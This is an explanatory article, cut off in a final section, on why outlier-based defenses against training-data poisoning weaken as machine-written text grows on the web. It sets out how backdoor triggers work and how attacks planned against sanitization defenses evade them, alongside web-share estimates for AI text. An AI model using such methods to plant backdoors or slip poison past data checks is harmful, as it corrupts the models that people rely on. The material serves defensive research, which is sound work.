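# Why outlier-based data defenses weaken when most training text is machine-written

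## What do outlier-based data defenses do, and what do they assume?

An outlier-based data defense screens a machine-learning model's training data for statistically unusual items, which an engineer can then delete or inspect. Developers of language models gather much of their training text automatically from the web, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to put text into a future model's training set. These collections are too large for people to read in full, and statistical screening is one of the few checks that work at this scale.

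Data poisoning means deliberately placing documents in training data to change a model's behavior. Some attackers want general damage, such as a spam filter that makes more mistakes. Others want a backdoor, which makes the model produce an output the attacker chose when its input contains a trigger (a particular word, phrase or mark) and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor because accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes, which is a major reason to examine the data itself. Crude poison contains odd words or broken text, while fluent poison reads like ordinary text.

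Benchmark leakage is a related problem that usually involves no attacker. Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If those questions or close variants appear in the training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates its ability. Many researchers call this contamination, a word that has a different meaning in statistics (explained below).

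Machine-written text is text that a language model, called the generator, wrote or substantially edited. Most of the defenses described here date from 2018 to 2021. Their designers tested them on photographs, film reviews, tweets, news stories and office e-mail, nearly all made by people, so the normal data in those experiments had the variety of human work.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

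Defenders can judge such a test by its detection rate, which is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean documents it flags. Even when the detection rate is high, most flagged documents can be clean, because clean documents far outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are poisoned, and a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test flags 90 poisoned documents and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of the documents it flags are poisoned. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer clean documents but miss more poisoned ones.

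Researchers often deal with this trade-off by fixing the false-positive rate in advance. *RAP* (2021) compared backdoor defenses for text classifiers by setting each defense's cut-off to allow it to reject 0.5%, 1%, 3% or 5% of clean training samples, then measuring both kinds of error on fresh samples. The chosen rate holds for new data only if new clean text resembles the clean text used to set the cut-off.

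### Perplexity, worked by hand

Many text defenses depend on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_N, perplexity is

PPL = [p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]^(−1/N).

The perplexity of a text with N tokens is one divided by the N-th root of the product of the tokens' probabilities. If every token had probability 1/k, the perplexity is k. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

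Suppose a model assigns the four words of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 1/4, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/8. Their product is 1/1,600, and the fourth root of 1,600 is about 6.3. On average, each word was as hard to guess as a choice among about six equally likely candidates.

Researchers have used "cf", a meaningless pair of letters, as a backdoor trigger. Inserting it into the example sentence gives "The cat cf sat down". If "cf" has a probability of 1/100,000, and the probability of "sat" drops to 1/20 because the text before it no longer makes sense, the product becomes 1/640,000,000. The perplexity is the inverse of the product's fifth root, or about 58, which is nine times the score without "cf". The same token has much less effect in a long document because the formula averages over all tokens. Added to 500 words with a perplexity of 6.3, it would raise the total only to about 6.5. How much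 a trigger changes the score therefore depends heavily on whether a test scores words, sentences or whole documents.

### Baseline, score and threshold

Every outlier test has a baseline, a score and a threshold. The baseline is the body of text, or the statistical model fitted to it, that the defense treats as normal. The score measures how far an item lies from the baseline, and the threshold determines which scores count as outliers. In the notation of *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the defender fits detector parameters β to the dataset, computes a score s_β for each item, discards every item whose score reaches a threshold τ, and trains the model on what remains.

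Their five example defenses share that skeleton and differ in what fills it:

- One takes the average of each class as its baseline and scores an item by its distance from that average.
- Another measures the distance only along the line that joins the two class averages, on the theory that other directions are irrelevant.
- A third trains a model on everything and scores an item by how badly the model fits it.
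- A fourth finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and scores an item by how much of it lies outside them.
- The last uses the whole dataset as its baseline and scores an item by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor.

All five defenses compute β from the full dataset, including the poison, because the defender doesn't yet know which examples are poisoned. The poison therefore slightly influences what counts as normal. A defender with a trusted clean sample can avoid this, but such samples are expensive and go out of date.

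### Tests that score words and documents

The simplest text defense is a perplexity filter. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which developers train a small reference model on the corpus (137 million parameters in the paper), compute the perplexity of every document, and discard the documents whose values lie farthest from the median. This removes gibberish because it is too unpredictable, and it can also remove endlessly repeated boilerplate because it is too predictable. Developers use such filters mainly to remove junk, which is easier to catch than an attacker's text.

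Running a model over a whole corpus is slow, so Seo and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs only token counts. They estimate how frequent each token is in the corpus, compute the mean logarithm and the spread of these frequencies within each document, and drop the documents farthest from the median on either measure. On a corpus of 6 billion tokens this took 15 minutes, against 216 GPU hours for the perplexity filter. In a side experiment, they mixed Chinese text into an English corpus. When the Chinese portion amounted to 1% of the English, the filter classed nearly all of it as noise. Once the portion passed 20%, the filter flagged much less of it, even though the Chinese documents were of the same kind, because the added text had shifted the baseline.

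Another count-based defense uses word-frequency ratios. The defender divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a reference dataset, then flags samples that contain words with high ratios. A word that occurs 300 times in the suspect dataset and 3 times in a reference dataset of equal size has a ratio of 100. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used such a test with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers, as the reference. They set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of the clean samples in a different public set. The ratio can expose an odd word that recurs across many documents, even if each document looks harmless when scored separately. It is also affected by any other difference between the two datasets, such as a change of topic or a word the generator uses often.

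ONION, a defense for text classifiers, scores single words. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, began from the observation that nearly all published text backdoors inserted a trigger without regard to context, which breaks the fluency of the sentence. Their method computes the perplexity p₀ of a sentence, deletes the words one at a time, and records the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without word i. The suspicion score of the word is

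fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

In the hand-worked example, deleting "cf" takes the perplexity from 58 back to 6.3, so "cf" scores about 51. Deleting "down" raises the perplexity to about 95, because "cf" weighs more heavily in the shorter sentence, so "down" gets a negative score. The baseline is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web text. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The researchers tuned the threshold on held-out data, choosing the smallest value that left accuracy on normal sentences intact.

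This works well against crude poison. Qi and colleagues attacked two kinds of classifier with five backdoor methods on three datasets. On average, ONION reduced the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point. In the case they analyzed most closely, a rare-word trigger in a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, attack success fell from 100% to 38%. ONION removed the trigger word from about three quarters of the poisoned sentences. The attack still succeeded in 18% of those, and in all of the sentences where ONION missed the word.

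ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 normal words per clean sentence, though 71% of clean sentences lost none. Most of the wrongly deleted words were rare. The deletions did no visible harm to a film-review classifier, but they show that a fluency test penalizes rare words even in clean text.

ONION normally examines sentences when a trained model is in use. Qi and colleagues also tried it on the training data of the same classifier, where it reduced the success of the rare-word attack from 100% to 13%. When the trigger was a whole ordinary sentence, success fell only from 100% to 97%. Each word of an ordinary sentence fits its neighbors, and deleting a few words leaves enough of the sentence for the model to learn from.

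The baseline has to suit the material. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applied ONION to computer programs and replaced GPT-2 with a model trained on source code, because most code is improbable under a model of English prose. ONION is still a standard point of comparison, and in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) its effect ranged from substantial to almost nothing, depending on the attack.

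### Tests that score a model's internal representations

A neural network turns each input into a series of long lists of numbers, one per layer. Each list is called a representation (or activations) and can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Several defenses look for outliers in this space rather than in the raw data, because a trigger that is hard to detect in the input can have a large effect inside the network. Training strengthens the network's response to whatever predicts the label, and a trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly.

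Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*) assumes that poisoned and clean items get the same label for different reasons. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training item, and sorts them by label. For each label, the defender then compresses the activations to about ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around moving centers.

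K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the data contains poison, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poison. The simplest rule compares their sizes. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, or 70 to 30 at worst, whereas a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. If the fit is good, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison, "assuming that the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data". The most reliable rule, which also took the most computation, was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and check whether the new network gives the excluded items their stated label or another.

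They tested one text dataset, a collection of film reviews. They added a nonsense word as a signature at the end of positive reviews, labeled these as negative, and let them form 10% of the negative class. Activation clustering separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error, but this poison was crude. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites image attacks with a fainter trigger, a single altered pixel, where the representations of poisoned and clean items do not separate well.

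Spectral signatures replace clusters with a direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. Take the items of one label, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of each, and subtract the average representation. The points are now centered on zero.
3. Stack the centered representations into a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction along which the points vary most.
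4. Give each item the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − average) · v)², the squared length of its projection onto v.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, repeat for every label, and train a new network on what is left.

The method discards one and a half times ε, the defender's upper estimate of the poisoned share. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. As few as 250 poisoned images could make a network misclassify more than 90% of the pictures that carried the trigger. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was typically within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same procedure found nothing useful when applied to the raw pixels. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into one class of pets to test whether a more varied baseline would hide the poison,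 and found that it did not.

Other attacks were harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) placed 100 poisoned images among 800 in a class and used the spectral test to discard 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the discarded images were poisoned, because the representations of poisoned and clean images overlapped.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses one weakness of the method, which is that the direction in which the data vary most may not be the one that separates poison from clean data. If clean images differ strongly in background color, for example, the top direction reflects that difference, and the poison lies along a direction with less variation. SPECTRE therefore estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data alone (the covariance measures how much the data vary in each direction). It uses robust estimators, which a small share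 of corrupted data cannot shift far. It then rescales the space so that clean data vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Any extra variation that remains in some direction points to the poison.

SPECTRE's last step is to score each whitened point to decide which ones to remove. A point's squared length works as a score when the poison is spread over many directions, and its projection onto the top direction works when the poison lies along one. SPECTRE's score interpolates between the two with a parameter α, which Hayase and colleagues set to 4 throughout.

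With 125 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones in the target class, a single-pixel backdoor succeeded 63% of the time with no defense. The plain spectral method raised that rate to 83% because it removed clean images and kept poisoned ones. SPECTRE reduced it to zero. But the guarantee for SPECTRE's robust estimator assumes that clean data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the researchers had to choose the number of dimensions carefully because no fixed number worked in every experiment.

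The spectral approach is still used. It is one stage of *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defense for networks that many separate parties train together. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examined the approach for models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data gave attackers a 100% success rate.

An isolation forest picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats this on each piece until every point is alone. It builds many random trees this way and scores each point by the average number of cuts needed to isolate it. Outliers get low scores because points far from the rest take fewer cuts to isolate. The method doesn't require the data to have clusters or a main direction. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) lists it among the popular approaches to anomaly detection. In 2026, Draganov and colleagues applied it to text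 alongside activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, giving all four methods numerical summaries of each document from a separate language model. None of the four stopped their attack, which used data from a biased generator.

### Tests that compare whole datasets

The methods so far judge single items. A two-sample test asks whether two whole collections could have come from the same source, for instance last year's web crawl and this year's. Rabanser and colleagues compared several such tests on image data:

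- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one numerical feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples.
- Maximum mean discrepancy works on many features at once. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples, so that the result is near zero when the samples match.
- A domain classifier is a model trained to tell which collection an item came from. If it beats a coin toss on held-out items, the collections differ.

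Two-sample tests detect a shift more reliably when it affects many samples than when it affects few. With the best method and 100 samples, Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift in 64% of cases when every sample was altered, and in 25% when one in ten was. Using 10,000 samples raised the lower figure only to 66%. They concluded that outlier detection might work better when a small share of samples is altered, and they did not offer their approach as a defense against deliberate attack. Two-sample tests generally do not identify which items caused the shift, although a domain classifier can at least rank them.

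A statistically significant result can also reflect a harmless difference. The tests flagged the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as different from each other. The sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. Nobody had tampered with the data, and the difference did no harm to classifiers.

### The contamination model

Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data, supplies a simple picture that fits nearly all these methods. Let P be the distribution of clean items and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. The defender sees draws from the mixture

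F = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

where ε is the poisoned share. This is the contamination model, and Tran and colleagues used it to analyze their spectral test. The defender knows F, at least approximately, and wants to recover P.

In this model, ε has to stay below one half because the data alone can't show which part of a mixture is clean, even when the split is 70% to 30%. Methods that use only the data treat the larger part as normal by convention. If poison made up 60% of a class, activation clustering with the size rule would discard the clean minority and keep the poison. Only outside knowledge, such as a trusted sample or correct labels, can show which part is clean.

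Besides a small ε, these defenses need P and Q to differ in a way that the score can measure. If a test flags every document in some region R, its detection rate is Q(R), the probability that a poisoned document falls in R, and its false-positive rate is P(R), the same probability for a clean document. The difference between these rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same region. When P and Q coincide, every test discards clean and poisoned text at the same rate, whatever its score or threshold.

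Tran and colleagues calculated a gap large enough for the spectral test to work. If neither clean nor poisoned representations have a variance above σ² in any direction, the test is guaranteed to separate the two groups, up to a small error, when the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. The guarantee requires averages about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart with 1% poison. Rare poison needs a wider gap because the test relies only on variance, and poison's effect on the overall variance is proportional to ε(1 − ε). The researchers noted that the constants are loose, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact values matter less than the fact that the required distance grows with the spread of the clean data and shrinks as poison becomes more common.

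### Failures before machine-written text was common

According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), the common sanitization defenses depend on poison lying far from clean data, and stronger attacks break them by removing that distance. The most systematic evidence comes from Koh and colleagues, who studied in 2018 whether attackers can pass outlier tests they have planned for.

They allowed the attacker to add poisoned items equal to 3% of the training data, and let each of the five defenses described earlier discard 5% of every class, which was enough to remove all the poison. The defenses worked against older attacks, which were designed without defenses in mind, but failed against attacks designed to get past them. These newer attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on e-mail from the company Enron from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of IMDB film reviews from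 12% to 29%.

Their explanation does not depend on the details of the attacks. Anomaly detectors suit independent accidents, such as faulty sensors and typing errors, but poisoned items can be coordinated. If a group of poisoned items are similar, each has the others as close neighbors, so a flexible baseline fitted to the combined data treats the group as another normal region. A rigid baseline, such as a class average, is harder to shift, but it leaves a wide zone inside the threshold where an item can still do damage.

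These results are limited to simple linear classifiers that treat text as a list of word counts, and to an attacker who knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. The poisoned items had to be valid word counts but not grammatical sentences, so a human reader or a perplexity filter might have caught many of them. Still, the e-mails and reviews were written by people and had the variety of human writing. Outlier tests could fail even on such text, so machine-written text is not the cause of every weakness they show now.

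### Three assumptions

These defenses assume that most of the text is clean. Data-only methods have no other way to tell clean text from poisoned text, and Chen and colleagues built the assumption into their size rule. Clean text must be the majority within whatever group the defender examines. A poisoner who controls a tiny fraction of a corpus may still control a large fraction of the documents on one narrow subject.

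Outlier-based defenses assume that poison differs from clean text on the score the defender computes, and that the difference is large relative to the spread of clean scores. Rare-word triggers satisfy this assumption under ONION, but ordinary sentences used as triggers mostly do not.

Outlier-based defenses assume that their baseline is trustworthy and stable. A threshold set on one body of text works on another only if clean text is similar in both, and a reference model or dataset helps only if it is sound. Chen and colleagues noted that an earlier outlier defense became much less effective without a clean, trusted dataset to train the detector on. In an experiment by Seo and colleagues, Chinese documents went from noise to normal text because there were more of them. Any other kind of text that grows from a trace to a large share of a corpus can shift a baseline in the same way.

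## How much training text is machine-written, and how uniform is it?

In August 2026 about a quarter of the pages in a large web crawl contained machine-written text, up from almost none before 2022. That may be enough to shift a baseline, since Chinese text equal to about a fifth of the English text shifted one in the experiment by Seo and colleagues. But these pages are still a minority, and machine-written documents narrow a baseline only if they are similar in whatever the test measures.

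### The share on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies training text for many language models. The sample covers every language and 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. The paper estimates that 24% of pages in the last crawl contained text that a model had generated or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

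Detectors of machine-written text wrongly flag some human pages and miss some machine-written ones, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. Let s be the fraction of machine-written pages that a detector catches, f the fraction of human pages it wrongly flags, and θ the true share of machine-written pages. The detector then flags a share

q = sθ + f(1 − θ), which gives θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

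The main detector in the study caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text in benchmark tests. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from crawls before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written text. At those rates, if the detector flagged 27% of the pages in a crawl, about 33% would actually be machine-written.

Visokay and colleagues included this kind of correction in a larger statistical model. The model also uses a second detector for English pages and lets the false-positive rate vary with language, page length and type of site. The two detectors tend to miss the same machine-written pages, which biases the estimate downward. The correction is least reliable outside English, where the main detector caught only 36% of the machine-written text in the benchmark.

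Machine-written text has spread unevenly across the web. The researchers ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to them. Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. It appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favors well-linked or institutional sites will therefore collect a smaller share of machine-written text than the overall average.

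Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, 10% showed significant signs of machine authorship. Pew used the same main detector but did not correct for its errors, which explains little of the gap. If the detector caught 72.5% of machine-written pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones, the corrected figure would be about 13%, still far below 32.8%.

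Two other differences probably matter more. Under Pew's settings, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the larger study. This suggests that Pew used a stricter cut-off, which would also miss more machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which helped remove 42% of all captures, while Pew mentions no such rule.

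Studies that count only new pages produce higher figures, since a crawl also contains many pages written before ChatGPT existed. In Pew's July 2026 sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine authorship, although only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which sampled English pages from the Internet Archive, classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025.

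The highest figure comes from an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Graphite looked only at English articles and listicles of at least 100 words, and counted a page when detectors judged most of its text machine-written or machine-assisted. The share of such pages has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues cite a much lower figure for American newspapers, from an audit of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 in which about 9% showed signs of machine authorship.

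| Source | Pages counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 crawl | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in that crawl | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
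| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles and listicles since early 2025 | about 50% |

If growth continued in a straight line, machine-written text would reach half of all crawled pages in late 2029, and half of English-only pages in early 2028. Graphite's plateau is a reason for caution about that projection, because the machine-written share of a crawl moves toward the share among new pages as they accumulate. If the share among new pages settled at or below half, machine-written text would never become a majority of the crawl.

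None of these figures measures a finished training set. Developers filter crawls and weight some sources more heavily than others, which may raise or lower the machine-written share.

### The share that developers add

Developers also produce machine-written text on purpose. The usual method is rephrasing, in which a generator rewrites a web page as, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the original page and the wording from the generator.

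*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest documented uses of machine-written training text. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text to train Trinity Large, an openly available language model with 400 billion parameters: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion of program code. The full mix held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. The report does not give the synthetic share of the mix, but it would be a little over 40% if all the generated text went into it once.

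Few developers disclose what share of their training text is synthetic. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased 2 trillion tokens and that several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Calculating the synthetic share would also require the size of each full training mix.

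Niklaus and colleagues also tested how much synthetic text helps. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, varied the synthetic share in steps of ten percentage points, and averaged the results over 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web dataset in their comparison scored 13.8. A mix with 10% synthetic text scored 15.1, an even mix scored 16.4, and mixes with 60% to 90% scored 16.7 or 16.8. In a separate comparison, training on synthetic text alone did 0.1 to 2 points worse than an even mix in all four formats they tried.

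These results give a developer reason to make more than half of a training mix machine-written, but not all of it. But the models were small, and the researchers caution that question-and-answer formats may raise benchmark scores partly because they resemble the benchmarks. They also cite an earlier study of more than 1,000 models in which about 30% machine-written text sped up training substantially, so the best share is unsettled.

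Whether "most" training text is machine-written therefore depends on which text is counted. Machine-written text is a minority of the web as a whole, and more clearly so on central, institutional and non-English sites. It makes up roughly half of new English articles. It was probably less than half of Trinity Large's training data, though not by a wide margin. It is the majority of any mix built to the 60–80% result. Datasets such as FinePhrase, the 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text that Niklaus and colleagues released, are machine-written by design. A defender who screens such a dataset before mixing it with other text has a baseline written entirely by models.

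### Predictability

The web figures count AI-edited text together with AI-generated text, and the two differ in style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 14 features of style. Only entropy (how unpredictable the text is) and lexical diversity (how varied its vocabulary is) were consistently informative about generated text across generators and subjects. Edited text stayed closer to its human source than to generated text, so some pages counted as machine-written may keep much of the variety of human writing.

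Perplexity gives the clearest sign that fully generated text has a narrower baseline. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 200 samples from M4, a public collection of human and machine-written texts. Human text averaged 40.0 ± 19.3 and machine-written text 30.2 ± 12.2, so the machine-written average was about a quarter lower and the spread more than a third smaller. The two groups still overlap widely, since their averages differ by only about half the human spread.

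Those numbers are directly relevant to perplexity filters but less so to ONION, because a document's average perplexity does not show how much it depends on any single word.

Creanga and Dinu also compressed the texts with gzip, a standard file-compression program. Machine-written text shrank to 58.7% of its original size and human text to 54.1%, so the machine-written text was less repetitive even though it was more predictable.

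The two measures can disagree because gzip saves space when a string of characters repeats one that appeared shortly before. A language model can also use patterns learned from English to predict words that are new to the document. A text that keeps introducing new but predictable words will therefore have low perplexity and compress poorly. Creanga and Dinu similarly suggest that models produce safe continuations while using a wider vocabulary than people do. In their data, distinct verbs made up 76% of all verbs used in machine-written text and 57% in human text.

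Length may account for part of this difference. The machine-written texts contained fewer verbs on average (50, against 62 in the human texts), which suggests they were shorter. Short texts contain less repetition for gzip to compress and give verbs fewer chances to recur. Most of the machine-written samples also came from Bloomz, an older model, so the exact figures may not hold for current generators. Across the web, Dolezal and colleagues found no relation between the monthly share of machine-written text and how well pages compress (p = 0.89). None of the text defenses described above scores compressibility, so the perplexity result is more relevant to them.

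### Wording and format

Models overuse some words and constructions so much that the effect shows up in counts across the web. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) examined 17 models and found that some structural features appeared about 169 times as often in their output as in the baseline text, while others appeared 3% as often. In Pew Research Center's samples of the English web, words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from 12 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 26 in January 2026. Em dashes nearly doubled over the same period.

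Such shifts affect tests that count words. A word-frequency ratio comparing a 2026 crawl with a 2023 reference crawl would give those favorite words a combined ratio of about two, even if nobody had tampered with the data. The token-frequency filter of Seo and colleagues estimates its frequencies from the corpus itself, so its standard for a normal document changes with the corpus.

Some generators produce much more repetitive text than others. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to turn web pages into math problems and compared 10,000 outputs from each. Of Qwen 3's outputs, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings. SmolLM2, a model of similar size, produced 1,897 different openings. It followed instructions less reliably and made more arithmetic errors, yet models trained on its output scored higher. The researchers call Qwen 3's behavior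 "template collapse" and conclude that variety matters more than strict formatting. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid the most uniform generators even if they care only about benchmark scores.

The evidence on people who write with a model's help comes mainly from computer code. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, between 2019 and mid-2026. The programs became more uniform in their choice of "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Many programmers chose 42, a joke from a novel by Douglas Adams. Among submissions that set a seed, the share that used 42 at least once rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% in May 2026.

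Burtch then measured how much the programs in each contest differed from one another, both in their literal text and in their apparent purpose and approach. The text comparison used counts of words and short sequences, with extra weight on rare ones. After ChatGPT's release, the average distance in literal text fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, or about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a starting level of 0.78. The distance in purpose and approach did not change significantly.

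The convergence was strongest in variable names and routine steps such as loading data, while calls to the learning algorithms showed none. Burtch attributes this to contestants telling the assistant which method they want and leaving the rest to its defaults. People who also let the assistant choose the method might converge on that too. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed, which may preserve more variety than other settings would.

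Submissions that were already similar became more so, while the most distinctive ones stayed about as distinctive as before. This uneven change in the baseline matters for outlier tests, especially those that measure distances between word counts, such as the class-average and nearest-neighbor defenses that Koh and colleagues attacked.

### Meaning

Researchers compare texts by meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a model called an encoder. Texts about similar things usually get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

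By this measure, machine-written web pages are somewhat more alike than human ones. Dolezal and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.0701 between pages they classified as machine-written or machine-assisted and 0.0526 between the others, a difference of 33%. Months with more machine-written text also had more similar pages overall (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). Both averages are close to zero, however, so two machine-written pages picked at random still have almost nothing in common. Some of the difference may reflect what people use models for. If they mostly generate marketing pages, those pages would resemble one another even if humans wrote them.

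The same study found no statistically significant correlation between the share of machine-written text and the similarity of writing styles (r = 0.24, p = 0.17). This is only weak evidence that styles have stayed varied, because the study had just 33 monthly samples. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level.

This result and Burtch's finding of convergence in form but not in approach can both be true, because they describe different kinds of variety in different populations. Burtch compared programs written for the same contest, where the task was fixed but people still chose their own method. Dolezal and colleagues compared pages on every subject, where the choice of subject can itself become more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues' style measure also came from embeddings of ordinary prose, which may miss the repeated phrases and names that a word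 count picks up.

Similarity is much higher when models all answer the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time and described the answers as forming two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across a range of open-ended prompts, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model.

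Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined those results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the baseline too low. The original study treated a similarity above 0.8 as convergence and compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and usually a length, so they score high even when their ideas differ, as when one describes time as a river and another as a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. The original study found that 61% of all same-prompt pairs passed 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the effect is real but smaller than the first comparison suggested.

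They also questioned the count of eight models. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing. The two-cluster description also did not fit answers from 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of those answers, and the rest were spread over many other images. The weaver appeared in 13.6% (an answer could contain more than one image).

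Neither study has a human baseline, so neither can show that people would give more varied answers. The river is an old and common image for time among people too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, but dropped them because they suspected that a majority were machine-written.

This kind of uniformity also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how many directions the embeddings vary in rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

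Rephrased training text is more varied than answers to a single prompt because the generator works from a different source page each time, which keeps the subjects about as varied as the pages. But the instructions repeat, and the openings and layouts may too, as they did with Qwen 3. In such a dataset, an embedding that mainly captures subject matter might show little loss of variety, while a word count would show a good deal.

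### Text length as a hidden factor

Another problem with embedding similarity is that some encoders respond strongly to text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The writers and topics stayed the same, yet average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 with the DeBERTa encoder, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With a third encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

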